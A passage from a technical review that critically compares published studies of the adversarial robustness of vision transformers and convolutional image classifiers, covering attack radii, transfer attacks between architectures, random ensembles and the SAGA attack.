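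Using the whole curve avoids having to choose a radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, rank models by the area under the curve, which is twice as large for P as for Q. Dividing the area by the clean accuracy gives the average size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on an image it originally got right. This is 0.37 grey levels for P and 0.18 for Q, so P is twice as hard to fool, but both models fail under changes too small for anyone to see. As Scionis and colleagues point out, the area doesn't show whether a model does better at small or at large radii.

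P is never behind Q in this example, but real curves can cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in training. At a radius of one grey level, an adversarially trained network kept 62% accuracy and one trained with a different robust loss kept 57%. At 8 grey levels, the adversarially trained network had fallen to 8%, behind the other at 27%. The transformer studies' disagreement can be explained without a crossing. ViT-S/16 was at least as accurate as ResNet50-32x4d at all four radii under AutoAttack, so the larger radius hides a gap but doesn't reverse it.

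Both groups worded their conclusions more broadly than the radii they tested justify. Mahmood and colleagues write that vision transformers provide no additional security over convolutional networks, which is right for changes of 8 grey levels or more but doesn't follow for smaller ones. Shao and colleagues specify "small perturbations" in their 2022 discussion of related work but omit the qualification from their abstract. In the same discussion, they describe the study by Mahmood and colleagues without mentioning that its white-box conclusion contradicts their own.

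### Which radius matters in practice

The usual radius for ImageNet today is 4/255, or about 0.016. That is about a quarter of the 0.062 that Mahmood and colleagues used and 16 times the smallest radius that Shao and colleagues used. The 0.062 radius is close to an older convention of 16/255, and three of the ImageNet defences that Dong and colleagues tested in 2019 were designed for that radius. Risse and colleagues found no reasons stated in the literature for the customary radii.

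The ten defended ImageNet models in the study by Scionis and colleagues kept between 27.7% and 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. The 2021 networks with standard training had already lost nearly all their accuracy at the smaller radius of 0.01, whatever their architecture. Without adversarial training, choosing a ViT over a ResNet therefore makes practically no difference for someone who needs protection at the usual radius.

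The smallest radius raises a different problem. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, and rounding to them erases a change of 0.001. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) worked out the effect of rounding on FGSM in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* Rounding cancels the attack completely if the changes are below half a grey level, and enlarges every change to a full level if they are between half a level and one level. They also found that 88% of 25 conference papers from 2019 on attacks produced arrays of numbers that weren't valid images.

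If the attacker has to supply a file at the network's own input size, the only valid image within 0.001 of the original is the original itself. Every model then keeps its full clean accuracy, and the 35-point gap under AutoAttack between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d disappears because the two are equally accurate on clean images.

Rounding is no defence, however, because the attacker can make larger changes. When rounding weakened an attack, Carlini and Wagner restored it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed in their experiments. The smallest change an image file can store is one grey level, a radius of 0.0039, which lies between two of the radii that Shao and colleagues tested with AutoAttack. ViT-S/16 led ResNet50-32x4d by about 6 points at the smaller radius and half a point at the larger, so its lead at one grey level is probably somewhere in between. An attacker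 restricted to whole grey levels has slightly fewer changes to choose from, so the true scores could be a little higher.

Resizing complicates the argument, since most photographs are larger than the network's input. Software that halves an image may average each block of four pixels. If it doesn't round the result, raising one of the four by one grey level raises the average by a quarter of a level, or 0.00098. A valid file can therefore produce a perturbation of about 0.001 at the network's input. But Bonnet and colleagues point out that the classifier does the resizing, so an attacker has to alter the image before that step. An attacker who may change each pixel in the file by one grey level can raise all four, which changes the network's input by a full level.

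A radius of 0.001 can still be useful for studying how a network behaves. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that a classifier should not treat two inputs differently when they differ by less than the precision of the image format. Even ViT-S/16 fails this test on about three images in ten.

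## Two later 2021 comparisons with a wider range of attacks

The studies described so far relied mostly on gradient attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. Two more studies from 2021 added other ways of measuring a perturbation, attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, and attacks that only query the network. Aldahdooh and colleagues posted theirs in June, and Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) followed in October with *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. Both groups concluded that transformers are more robust, but their detailed results are more mixed.

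### Seven transformers against three convolutional networks

Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked three vision transformers (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), four "hybrid" transformers with added components for local detail, and three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and VGG16). The hybrids were ViT-Res, which has a ResNet front end, two tokens-to-token models (T2T-ViT-14 and T2T-ViT-24), and TNT-S, which uses a small inner transformer to process the pixels of each patch.

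They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten networks classified correctly, so errors on unattacked images can't affect the success rates. This excludes every image that VGG16 gets wrong, more than a quarter of the validation set, so the remaining images are probably easier than average.

The table shows which networks had the lowest attack success rates. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values.

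| Attack | Limit | Most robust | The two ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 | 400, or about 0.7 grey levels per value | ViT-L, T2T-ViT-24, TNT-S | behind these three |
| PGD, L2 | 2, or about 1.3 grey levels per value | hybrids | behind the plain ViTs too |
| C&W, L2 | none | ViT-L | level with most others |
| PGD, L∞ | 1 grey level | ViT-S | level with ViT-L, ahead of ViT-B |
| FGSM, L∞ | 1 grey level | hybrids | behind ViT-L, ahead of ViT-S and ViT-B |
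| C&W, L∞ | 8 grey levels | ViT-B, ViT-L | behind these two |
| RayS, L∞ | 8 grey levels | hybrids, especially T2T-ViT-24 | behind the hybrids |

A transformer comes first in every row, though not always the same one. The paper concludes that "either vanilla ViTs or hybrid-ViTs" are more robust than convolutional networks, which compares the best of seven transformers with the best of three convolutional networks. If all ten were equally robust and chance decided the order, a transformer would still come first 70% of the time. ViT-B is less robust than a ResNet under both PGD and FGSM at one grey level.

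The order changes again at four grey levels. PGD fooled ViT-S, the most robust network at one grey level, on 99.9% of the images. It fooled ResNeXt-50 on 98.4%, the lowest rate among the ten networks. The 16 images on which PGD failed against ResNeXt-50 are weak evidence that this network is more robust, because PGD very probably missed adversarial examples for them. It took ten steps of a tenth of the radius, the same short path as in the Google study, and in the tests by Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack reduced both networks to 0.0% accuracy at a smaller radius.

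Aldahdooh and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, and ViT-S again did best. But they plot the success rate averaged over radii of one, two and four grey levels. Shao and colleagues found almost no accuracy left at 1.3 grey levels, so nearly all of the difference between models must come from the smallest radius. Averaging over the three radii shrinks that difference to a third, so a gap of six points at one grey level would appear as two.

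Their AutoAttack may also have differed from the standard one. They describe the usual components, but they used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks. According to the library's current documentation for *art.attacks.evasion*, the default AutoAttack runs DeepFool instead of FAB and leaves out the targeted attacks.

### Image quality and preprocessing

When success rates didn't distinguish the networks, Aldahdooh and colleagues compared the perturbations. JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, fooled every network on all 100 images they tried. They called the plain ViTs more robust because the changes to individual pixels were large and spread over a wide range of spatial frequencies. But attacks of this kind are designed to alter as few pixels as possible, and JSMA had to alter more pixels to fool the convolutional networks, so by that measure the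 convolutional networks were harder to fool.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also treated a network as more robust if its attacked images looked worse. This makes sense for an attack that stops at the smallest perturbation it can find. But PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the damage to the image depends partly on how the attack works. They recognize a version of this problem for FGSM, whose perturbations all have the same L2 norm.

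The frequency results from the two studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Aldahdooh and colleagues looked at which frequencies attacks change, and found that perturbations for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies. Benz and colleagues looked at which frequencies networks rely on in clean images. They found that removing high frequencies hurt ResNets more than ViTs, and concluded that convolutional networks rely more on high frequencies. The results don't contradict each other, but neither explains why one network is easier to fool.

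A separate experiment tested defences that need little computation and process the image before classification, such as JPEG compression. Aldahdooh and colleagues computed PGD perturbations of four grey levels without taking the defence into account. Compression then reduced ResNet-50's error from 98.7% to 27.9%, but ViT-B's only from 99.5% to 90.2%. Median smoothing produced a similar difference. The researchers attribute this difference to the frequencies that such methods remove.

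They then used expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the perturbation to work after a range of preprocessing steps. With JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error rose to 85.4% and ViT-B's to 94.8%. ResNet-50 had a lower error than ViT-B and ViT-L under all five defences, and than ViT-S under four. T2T-ViT-24 had the lowest error under all five. The abstract's statement that transformers are more robust to these adaptive attacks therefore holds for some hybrids but not for the original ViTs.

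### Success rates below one grey level

Benz and colleagues compared ResNets and MLP-Mixer with two versions each of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k and one trained only on ImageNet-1k. They used 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and ran PGD for 20 steps at radii from 0.1 to 3 grey levels. At Foolbox's default step size, 20 steps cover only two thirds of the radius, half the distance covered with the library's default number of steps.

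Unlike Aldahdooh and colleagues, they counted every wrong label after the attack as a success, including the network's errors on clean images. If E is the clean error and S the published success rate, both in percent, the share of initially correct images that the attack fools is

(S − E) / (100 − E)

This assumes that the attack never makes a network correctly classify an image it had misclassified. In the table, each cell for 0.1 and 0.3 grey levels gives the published rate and then the corrected rate, in percent. The last two columns give the average L2 size of the smallest perturbations that C&W and DeepFool found, and a larger number means a more robust network.

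| Model | Clean error | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.3 | PGD, 1 | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 9.3 | 22.6 / 14.7 | 63.6 / 59.9 | 97.5 | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-21k | 10.7 | 22.8 / 13.5 | 60.1 / 55.3 | 95.8 | 0.459 | 0.548 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-1k | 14.4 | 29.2 / 17.3 | 68.3 / 63.0 | 96.8 | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet-1k | 20.8 | 44.9 / 30.4 | 77.0 / 71.0 | 97.1 | 0.335 | 0.261 |
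| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 29.5 / 18.2 | 63.4 / 57.5 | 96.2 | 0.375 | 0.339 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0 | 41.1 / 26.4 | 67.3 / 59.1 | 92.1 | 0.297 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 35.8 / 31.0 | 86.3 / 85.3 | 99.5 | 0.371 | 0.287 |
| ResNet-50-swsl | 3.7 | 39.4 / 37.1 | 90.2 / 89.8 | 98.4 | 0.380 | 0.149 |

At a radius of 0.1 grey levels, errors on clean images make up a large part of the published rates. Benz and colleagues report that transformers and Mixers can be less robust than convolutional networks at this radius, and give Mixer-L as an example. But Mixer-L misclassifies 20% of the clean images, compared with 7% for ResNet-50. With a correction for these errors, Mixer-L goes from five points behind ResNet-50 to slightly ahead, and the ImageNet-1k ViT-L goes from nine points behind to a tie.

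The choice of images adds to the distortion. The ImageNet-1k ViT-B and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on the ImageNet validation set, at 76.7% and 76.1%, but on the competition images ResNet-50 reaches 93.0% and ViT-B only 85.6%. Convolutional networks were the standard classifiers in 2017, so the competition's organizers may have picked images that suited these networks.

At 0.3 grey levels, the correction hardly matters and the transformers' lead is large. PGD fools ResNet-50 on 86.3% of the images, the ImageNet-1k ViT-B on 68.3% and the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k on 63.6%. The two ViT-Bs differ by only 4.7 points, so extra data can't explain most of the lead over ResNet-50. At one grey level, all networks in the table fail on more than 92% of the images, and ViT-B's lead over ResNet-50 is two or three points.

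Self-attention can't be necessary for the lead either, since Mixer-B has none and scores about the same as ViT-B at 0.3 grey levels. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer*, a 2022 critique, argues that such comparisons often credit self-attention without fairly testing its contribution. Benz and colleagues themselves say it is nearly impossible to rule out factors other than architecture when using public checkpoints.

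### Success rate and smallest perturbation

An evaluator can measure the minimum distance each image has to move before the model's label for it changes, instead of counting the images on which an attack fools the model within one radius. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced the software of that name, calls this minimum distance the most comparable measure of robustness.

The transformers' lead is smaller by this measure. ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k has an average C&W distance of 0.468, about 26% higher than ResNet-50's 0.371. The ImageNet-1k version's distance is 0.408, only 10% higher than ResNet-50's. The ImageNet-1k ViT-L has a lower distance than ResNet-50, at 0.335, although PGD at 0.3 grey levels fooled that ViT-L less often than it fooled ResNet-50.

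PGD needs a radius of 0.5 grey levels to fool the pretrained ViT-B on 86.5% of the images, but only 0.3 to reach about the same rate on ResNet-50. By this measure, ViT-B withstands a radius about 67% larger. This ratio needn't match the one from C&W, because C&W minimizes the L2 norm while PGD limits the largest change to any value, and the size of a network's advantage can depend on the norm.

Errors on clean images can also distort the distances. An image that the network already misclassifies needs no perturbation, and Benz and colleagues don't say whether they counted such images as zeros. If they did, dividing the average by the clean accuracy gives the average distance for images that the network initially classified correctly, which would be 0.42 for the ImageNet-1k ViT-L and 0.40 for ResNet-50. ViT-L would then be slightly more robust by this measure after all.

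C&W and DeepFool can both miss closer adversarial examples, so the smaller of their two average perturbation sizes is closer to the true minimum. DeepFool's average was smaller for eight of the ten networks in the study. For ResNet-50-swsl, which was pretrained on 940 million web images, DeepFool's average was 0.149 and C&W's was 0.380, so C&W's perturbations were evidently much larger than necessary.

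Under DeepFool, the ImageNet-1k ViT-B leads ResNet-50 by 7%, and the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k leads it by 48%. Pretraining seems to matter much more here than under PGD. But the two ViT-Bs were also trained with different recipes, so the larger dataset may not be the cause.

### Attacks that only query the network

Benz and colleagues also ran attacks that never use the network's gradients. In the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the attacker sees only the network's output label. The attack starts with an image so noisy that the network misclassifies it, then proposes small steps that combine a random sideways move with a move towards the original image. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong, so it follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the original.

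On 100 images, the gradient-free attack reached an average L2 distance of 3.98 for the pretrained ViT-B, 7.41 for the pretrained ViT-L and 1.74 for ResNet-50. This is some evidence against pure gradient masking. If the ViTs only appeared robust because their gradients were unreliable for PGD and C&W, an attack without gradients should have succeeded with perturbations about as small as those for ResNet-50.

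The evidence is limited because the Boundary Attack stopped far from the smallest adversarial perturbations. Its distance is more than eight times the C&W distance for ViT-B, 16 times for ViT-L and about five times for ResNet-50, although the C&W distances for the two pretrained ViTs are nearly equal. The Boundary Attack thus overstates the robustness of every network, and more so for the transformers. On ViT-B, it could have exposed masking only if C&W had missed almost all adversarial perturbations smaller than about 4.

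More queries would have reduced the distances. *BO-DBA* (2021) reports that the Boundary Attack matches white-box attacks only after millions of queries. Benz and colleagues don't give their number of queries, but Foolbox limits the attack to 25,000 steps by default.

According to *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2021), a ViT's sensitivity to noise differs greatly from one part of the image to another. This should slow the search, because the Boundary Attack reduces the noise everywhere at once, and a step fails if it removes noise from a sensitive region, even when most of the noise elsewhere is unnecessary. The paper's method instead tries to remove the noise from one patch at a time, starting with large patches, and keeps each removal that leaves the image misclassified.

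Starting the Boundary Attack this way cut its median distance on a small ViT from 7.96 to 3.54 with the same number of queries. The reduction was 43% to 58% across five transformers and hybrids, compared with 28% to 49% across four convolutional networks on a dataset of smaller images. Another attack with the same starting method reached 1.24 on the small ViT. Much of the plain Boundary Attack's distance on a ViT is therefore noise that the attack hasn't yet removed.

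The second query-based attack, Bandits, estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It was allowed 10,000 queries per image and changes with an L2 norm of up to 5. It fooled ViT-B on 91 of 100 images and ResNet-50 on 94, which is no clear difference, but successful attacks took an average of 1,307 queries on ViT-B and 743 on ResNet-50. The limit of 5 is more than ten times the average C&W distance for either network, so adversarial examples almost certainly existed for most of the images on which Bandits failed, and the test mainly measures how hard they are to find. This also applies to the RayS test in the June study, which allowed 2,000 queries at a radius where gradient attacks fool nearly every undefended network.

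### Two images with a stripe

To explain the difference, Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to tell apart just two images, one of a vertical black stripe on a grey background and one of a horizontal black stripe on the same background. The networks were a convolutional network, a ViT, and a fully connected network, in which every input has its own weight. Each had 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters.

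| Network | C&W distance | DDN distance |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

DDN is another attack that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation. Both attacks needed a smaller change to fool the convolutional network than to fool the other networks. The perturbation for the convolutional network consisted of stripes repeated across the whole image, while the one for the fully connected network was mainly a single stripe in the centre. Benz and colleagues attribute this to shift invariance, which means that a convolutional network responds to a stripe wherever it appears, so an attacker can add faint stripes everywhere and their effects accumulate.

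Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proposed the idea in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* and proved a version of it for linear classifiers. Suppose a linear classifier with a unit-length weight vector w must give the same label to an image x and every shifted copy of it, where pixels that leave one edge return at the other. Averaged over all shifts, the score w · x equals m(w) · m(x), where m(x) is the sum of the d pixel values divided by √d. The margin, or gap between two classes, can therefore be no larger than the difference between their values of m, which depend only on average brightness.

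For an image with one white dot (+1) on a grey background (0) and another with one black dot (−1), the margin is 2 without the shift-invariance requirement and 2/√d with it, where d is the number of pixels. In a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the requirement reduces the margin to about 0.009. Singla and colleagues also found the effect in trained networks. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant convolutional ones, and making a convolutional network less shift-invariant made it more robust.

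However, the theorem doesn't explain the stripe experiment. An image with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe of the same size have the same average brightness, so a shift-invariant linear classifier couldn't separate them. The convolutional network must have used a nonlinear feature such as the stripe's direction, and the repeated stripes are only indirect evidence of why it was easier to fool.

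The measured distances are also inconsistent between attacks and between versions of the paper. DDN's distance for the ViT is more than twice C&W's, so DDN clearly missed closer adversarial examples. An earlier workshop paper by Benz, Zhang and colleagues, *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, gives a DDN distance of 13.91 for the convolutional network instead of 17.36, with the other five numbers unchanged. Its abstract attributes the lower robustness of convolutional networks to shift invariance, while the October version attributes it only "partially" to shift invariance and calls the link vague.

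Under C&W, the fully connected network, which has no patches or self-attention, comes within 10% of the ViT. If the experiment carries over to photographs, it suggests a weakness of convolution rather than a strength of transformers. It is uncertain whether a ResNet shares this weakness, because it is only partly shift-invariant: it pads the edges of the image and skips positions as its grid shrinks.

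## Attacks transferred between transformers and convolutional networks

Four of the 2021 studies also ran transfer attacks between ViTs and convolutional networks, and all found that perturbations computed on convolutional networks usually failed to fool ViTs. Shao and colleagues and Benz and colleagues counted this as further evidence that ViTs are more robust. But a perturbation can also fail to transfer because the two models have different weaknesses, even if neither is more robust.

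### The transfer rate

Mahmood and colleagues define the transfer rate from a source model i to a target model j. They take m images that both models classify correctly, attack each one using the source, and count how many the target then misclassifies:

t(i, j) = (1/m) · Σₖ 1[Cⱼ(Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ)) ≠ yₖ]

Aᵢ(xₖ, yₖ) is the image xₖ after the attack on the source, and Cⱼ is the label the target gives it. The bracket is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Errors on clean images can't affect the rate, because both models classify the clean images correctly. But the rate also includes perturbations that failed to fool the source, so a weak attack on the source lowers it too.

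The rate also depends on the attack. For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD and MIM (PGD with momentum) on 1,000 images and reported the highest of the three rates.

### Why one grey level shows almost no transfer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested transfer with PGD at a radius of one grey level. For the models pretrained on JFT-300M, perturbations computed on a ViT lowered the paired ResNet's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and those computed on the ResNet lowered the ViT's accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The same attack cut each model's accuracy to below 20% when the perturbations were computed on that model.

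A transferred attack is much less efficient than a white-box attack, so it needs a larger radius to have a visible effect. We can roughly estimate how much larger with the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. In that model, a white-box attack moves every pixel value in the direction that increases the target model's loss. If a perturbation from another model moves a fraction q of the values in that direction and the rest in the opposite direction, and all values matter equally, its effect is 2q − 1 times that of the white-box attack at the same radius.

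With q = 0.51, the transferred perturbation has 2% of the effect of a white-box attack with the same radius. At one grey level, it does very little damage, as much as a white-box attack at 0.02 grey levels. At 16 grey levels, it matches a white-box attack at 0.32. In the white-box tests by Benz and colleagues, PGD at 0.3 grey levels fooled a ResNet-50 on 86% of the images. Real networks aren't linear, but the example shows how the same slight overlap between two models can have a negligible effect at one radius and a large one at another.

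Bhojanapalli and colleagues also didn't transfer perturbations from one ResNet to another or from one ViT to another. Without that baseline, their results can't show whether perturbations transferred poorly because the architectures differed or because perturbations of one grey level hardly transfer between any models.

In their full results under PGD, all 12 pairs of models lose more accuracy when the perturbation is transferred from the ViT to the ResNet than the other way. Many of the differences are well under a percentage point, and the pairs share the same test images, so the 12 results aren't independent. But studies with larger radii found a difference in the same direction.

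### Transfer at 16 grey levels

Mahmood and colleagues used a radius of 0.062 on ImageNet, or about 16 grey levels. The table gives their transfer rates in percent, with the source model on the left and the target at the top. (The paper's description of its set-up swaps the two, but its worked examples confirm this reading.) The number after the third ViT is the side length of its input images in pixels, which is 224 for the other two.

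| Source | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16 (512) | BiT-M-R50x1 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 | 40.0 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| ViT-L/16 (512) | 28.0 | 43.4 | – | 34.3 | 28.4 | 23.2 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 | – | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 55.3 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 89.4 | – |

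Perturbations transfer at rates near 90% between the two ViTs with the same input size and between the two ordinary ResNets. The rate is 43.7% from ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50 and 18.8% in the opposite direction.

However, the rates are also low between networks without self-attention. BiT is a ResNet, yet only 24.7% of the perturbations computed on BiT-M-R50x1 fool ResNet-50. Transfer between BiT-M-R50x1 and the much larger BiT-M-R152x4 is similarly rare, at 24.9% in one direction and 28.0% in the other. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from BiT-M-R50x1 fool ResNet-164 on 9.0% of images, while those from ViT-L/16 fool it on 14.8%. Differences in training data, training recipe or size could therefore also cause low transfer.

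Input size also seems to matter. Perturbations made on the 512-pixel version of ViT-L/16 fool the 224-pixel version on only 43.4% of images, even though the two have the same layers. Perturbations transferred from ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50 succeed at about the same rate. Resizing an attacked image to fit the target probably damages the perturbation, so some of the low rates in the table may have little to do with architecture.

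The choice of attack changes the transfer rates by more than a factor of two. From ViT-L/16 to ResNet-50, the rate is 43.7% for MIM, 42.4% for FGSM and 19.6% for PGD. Mahmood and colleagues limited PGD and MIM to ten steps so that the perturbation wouldn't fit the source model too closely. If they kept the step size from their white-box tests, a twentieth of the radius, ten steps could cover only half of the permitted distance, and both attacks would have lower rates than they could reach with the full radius.

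Benz and colleagues also allowed perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, and used seven steps of iterated FGSM, which is PGD without a random start. Their white-box success rates include errors on clean images. Assuming their transfer rates do too, the last column below corrects them in the same way as the white-box rates, in percent.

| Source | Target | Published rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
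| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 31.7 | 26.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | 17.7 | 9.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet-50 | 30.9 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-L/16 | 13.6 | 3.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-50 | 32.0 | 26.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixer-B/16 | 28.4 | 16.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT-B/16 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

The corrected rates are lower bounds, because a perturbation from another model may occasionally change a wrong prediction to the right one. With the correction, perturbations from ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 almost three times as often as perturbations from ResNet-50 fool ViT-B/16. In the published rates, the ratio is less than two.

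Perturbations also transfer poorly between ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, although Mixer has no self-attention. Perturbations crafted on Mixer-B/16 fool ResNet-50 about as often as those crafted on ViT-B/16 do.

### Why ViT perturbations transfer better

Shao and colleagues used only FGSM for their transfer attacks, because earlier work had found that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. They tested radii up to 0.1, about 25 grey levels, and published the rates as heat maps. They too found that perturbations from convolutional networks rarely fool ViTs, and that perturbations from ViTs fool convolutional networks more often. At large radii, perturbations from ViTs sometimes fooled convolutional networks more often than perturbations from other convolutional networks did.

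They explain this by extending their account of white-box robustness. They argue that convolutional networks rely on rapidly varying patterns that differ from model to model, so a perturbation that exploits those patterns works mostly on the model it was made for. An attack on a ViT has to change features that other models also use.

This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. They filtered perturbations by spatial frequency only in their white-box experiments. A direct test would remove the high frequencies from a perturbation made to fool a ResNet, scale the rest up to the full radius and see whether it fooled ViTs more often.

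The targets may also differ in how well they tolerate noise in general. Even random noise of 16 grey levels can make a network misclassify some images, and a network that misclassifies more of them will have a higher transfer rate whatever the source model. In the label maps that Mahmood and colleagues drew for one image per dataset, the ViTs handled random noise well, while the ordinary ResNets were very sensitive to it. The transfer tables don't include rates for random noise of the same size, so they don't show how much of the transfer is due to this effect rather than to weaknesses the two models share.

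The asymmetry also appears between convolutional networks, and it is nearly absent in some pairings of a transformer with a convolutional network. In the ImageNet results, perturbations made for ResNet-50 fool BiT-M-R50x1 on 55.3% of images, but those made for BiT-M-R50x1 fool ResNet-50 on only 24.7%. This gap is larger than the one between ViT-L/16 and ResNet-50. Between the 512-pixel ViT and ResNet-50, the gap almost disappears, with rates of 28.4% to ResNet-50 and 24.7% from it. It slightly reverses when that ViT is paired with ResNet-152.

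### Different weaknesses, not fewer

A low transfer rate between two models is little evidence of how robust either one is. For example, one imaginary classifier might use only the first pixel of an image and another only the second, with each changing its label if its pixel changes by one grey level. Both would be extremely fragile, but an attack on one would never fool the other, so the transfer rate would be zero in both directions.

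Perturbations crafted on BiT-M-R50x1 fool ViT-L/16 on 8.4% of ImageNet images, but white-box APGD at the same radius fools ViT-L/16 on all 1,000 images. The low transfer rate means that BiT is a poor source of attacks on this ViT.

A ranking of targets by transfer rate depends on the list of sources. Benz and colleagues used two ViTs, two Mixers and four ResNets, so each ResNet faced three sources from its own family and each ViT faced only one. Across all seven other models, the published attack success rate averages 45.6% against ResNet-50 and 31.4% against ViT-B/16. Leaving out sources from the target's own family reduces the gap from 14 percentage points to 9, so about a third of ViT-B/16's advantage came from facing fewer sources from its own family.

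An attacker can also choose a source model whose attacks transfer better. Mahmood and colleagues trained substitute models to imitate a target on CIFAR-10, using labels that the target supplied. They then used MIM at a radius of 0.031 to generate attacks on the substitutes and tested them on the target. With a tenth of the training images, ViT-L/16 kept 84.4% accuracy against attacks from a VGG-16 substitute, but only 53.0% against those from a ViT-B/32 substitute that, like the target, was pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

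Attacks made with the same ViT-B/32 without pretraining left ViT-L/16 with 92.4% accuracy, so it was an even worse substitute than the convolutional VGG-16. Sharing an architecture didn't help here unless the substitute had also learned useful features, which is another reason not to attribute every low transfer rate to the difference between attention and convolution.

### A defence built on low transfer

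If a perturbation rarely fools both types of model, a defender might combine the two. Mahmood and colleagues tested an ensemble of one ViT and one BiT network, where each image is classified by one of them, chosen at random. For ImageNet, they used ViT-L/16 with 512-pixel images and BiT-M-R152x4.

Suppose an attack fools the ViT on every image and transfers to BiT at a rate t. The ensemble picks each model half the time, so the average success rate is (1 + t)/2. The measured transfer rate from this ViT to this BiT network is 26.3%, which gives an average success rate of 63.15%. The ensemble would keep about 37% accuracy, while the ViT alone would keep none.

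The ensemble did well against attackers who couldn't see the weights. The researchers first tested it with RayS, an attack that uses only the output label, allowing 10,000 queries per image. The ensemble's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. In another test, the attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training images and used a pretrained ViT-B/32 as the substitute model. The ensemble's accuracy was 57%, 26.2 points higher than a single model's. The defence barely reduced clean accuracy, which was 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

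The random choice of model may account for part of the gain against RayS. That attack searches for the point where the label changes, and the search can go wrong if the same image gets different labels on different queries. An attacker could send each image several times and compare the labels. Testing an ensemble of two ViTs that also chooses between its models at random would help show how much of the protection comes from combining different architectures.

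### SAGA

The ensemble fails against an attacker who has both sets of weights. To show this, Mahmood and colleagues designed the self-attention gradient attack, SAGA, which looks for one perturbation that fools both models. At each step it adds their gradients:

G = α_c · ∂L_c/∂x + α_v · φ ⊙ ∂L_v/∂x

L_c is the convolutional network's loss and L_v is the ViT's. The weights α_c and α_v set the influence of each model, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays value by value. As in PGD, the attack then moves every pixel value one small step in the direction of G's sign.

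The factor φ is a map of where in the image the ViT attends. To compute it, the attack averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer and mixes them equally with the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut around self-attention. It then multiplies the matrices from all layers together and multiplies the product by the image.

The attack's success depends heavily on the two α weights. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3's accuracy fell to 0.1%, while ViT-L/16's was still 94.9%. One likely reason is that BiT's gradient was much larger and determined the sign of nearly every component of the sum. With a weight of 0.9998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for BiT, the accuracies were 27.3% and 24.7%.

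On ImageNet, the paper's main text reports an average success rate of 91.8% for SAGA, but the supplement lists accuracies under attack of 13.3% for the ViT and 12.0% for BiT, which imply an average success rate of 87.3%. Both figures are far above the 63% expected from an attack on the ViT alone.

According to the supplement's figures, the ViT withstood the attack on 13.3% of images and BiT on 12.0%, so at least 74.7% of the images had a single perturbation at this radius that fooled both. The ordinary transfer attack from this ViT had fooled BiT on only 26.3%, so an attack on one model usually doesn't find these perturbations.

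Mahmood and colleagues compared SAGA with a basic attack that adds the gradients without tuned weights or an attention map. SAGA did better on all three datasets, but because the basic attack lacks both features, the comparison doesn't show whether the attention map adds anything beyond the tuned weights.

### Self-ensemble and token refinement

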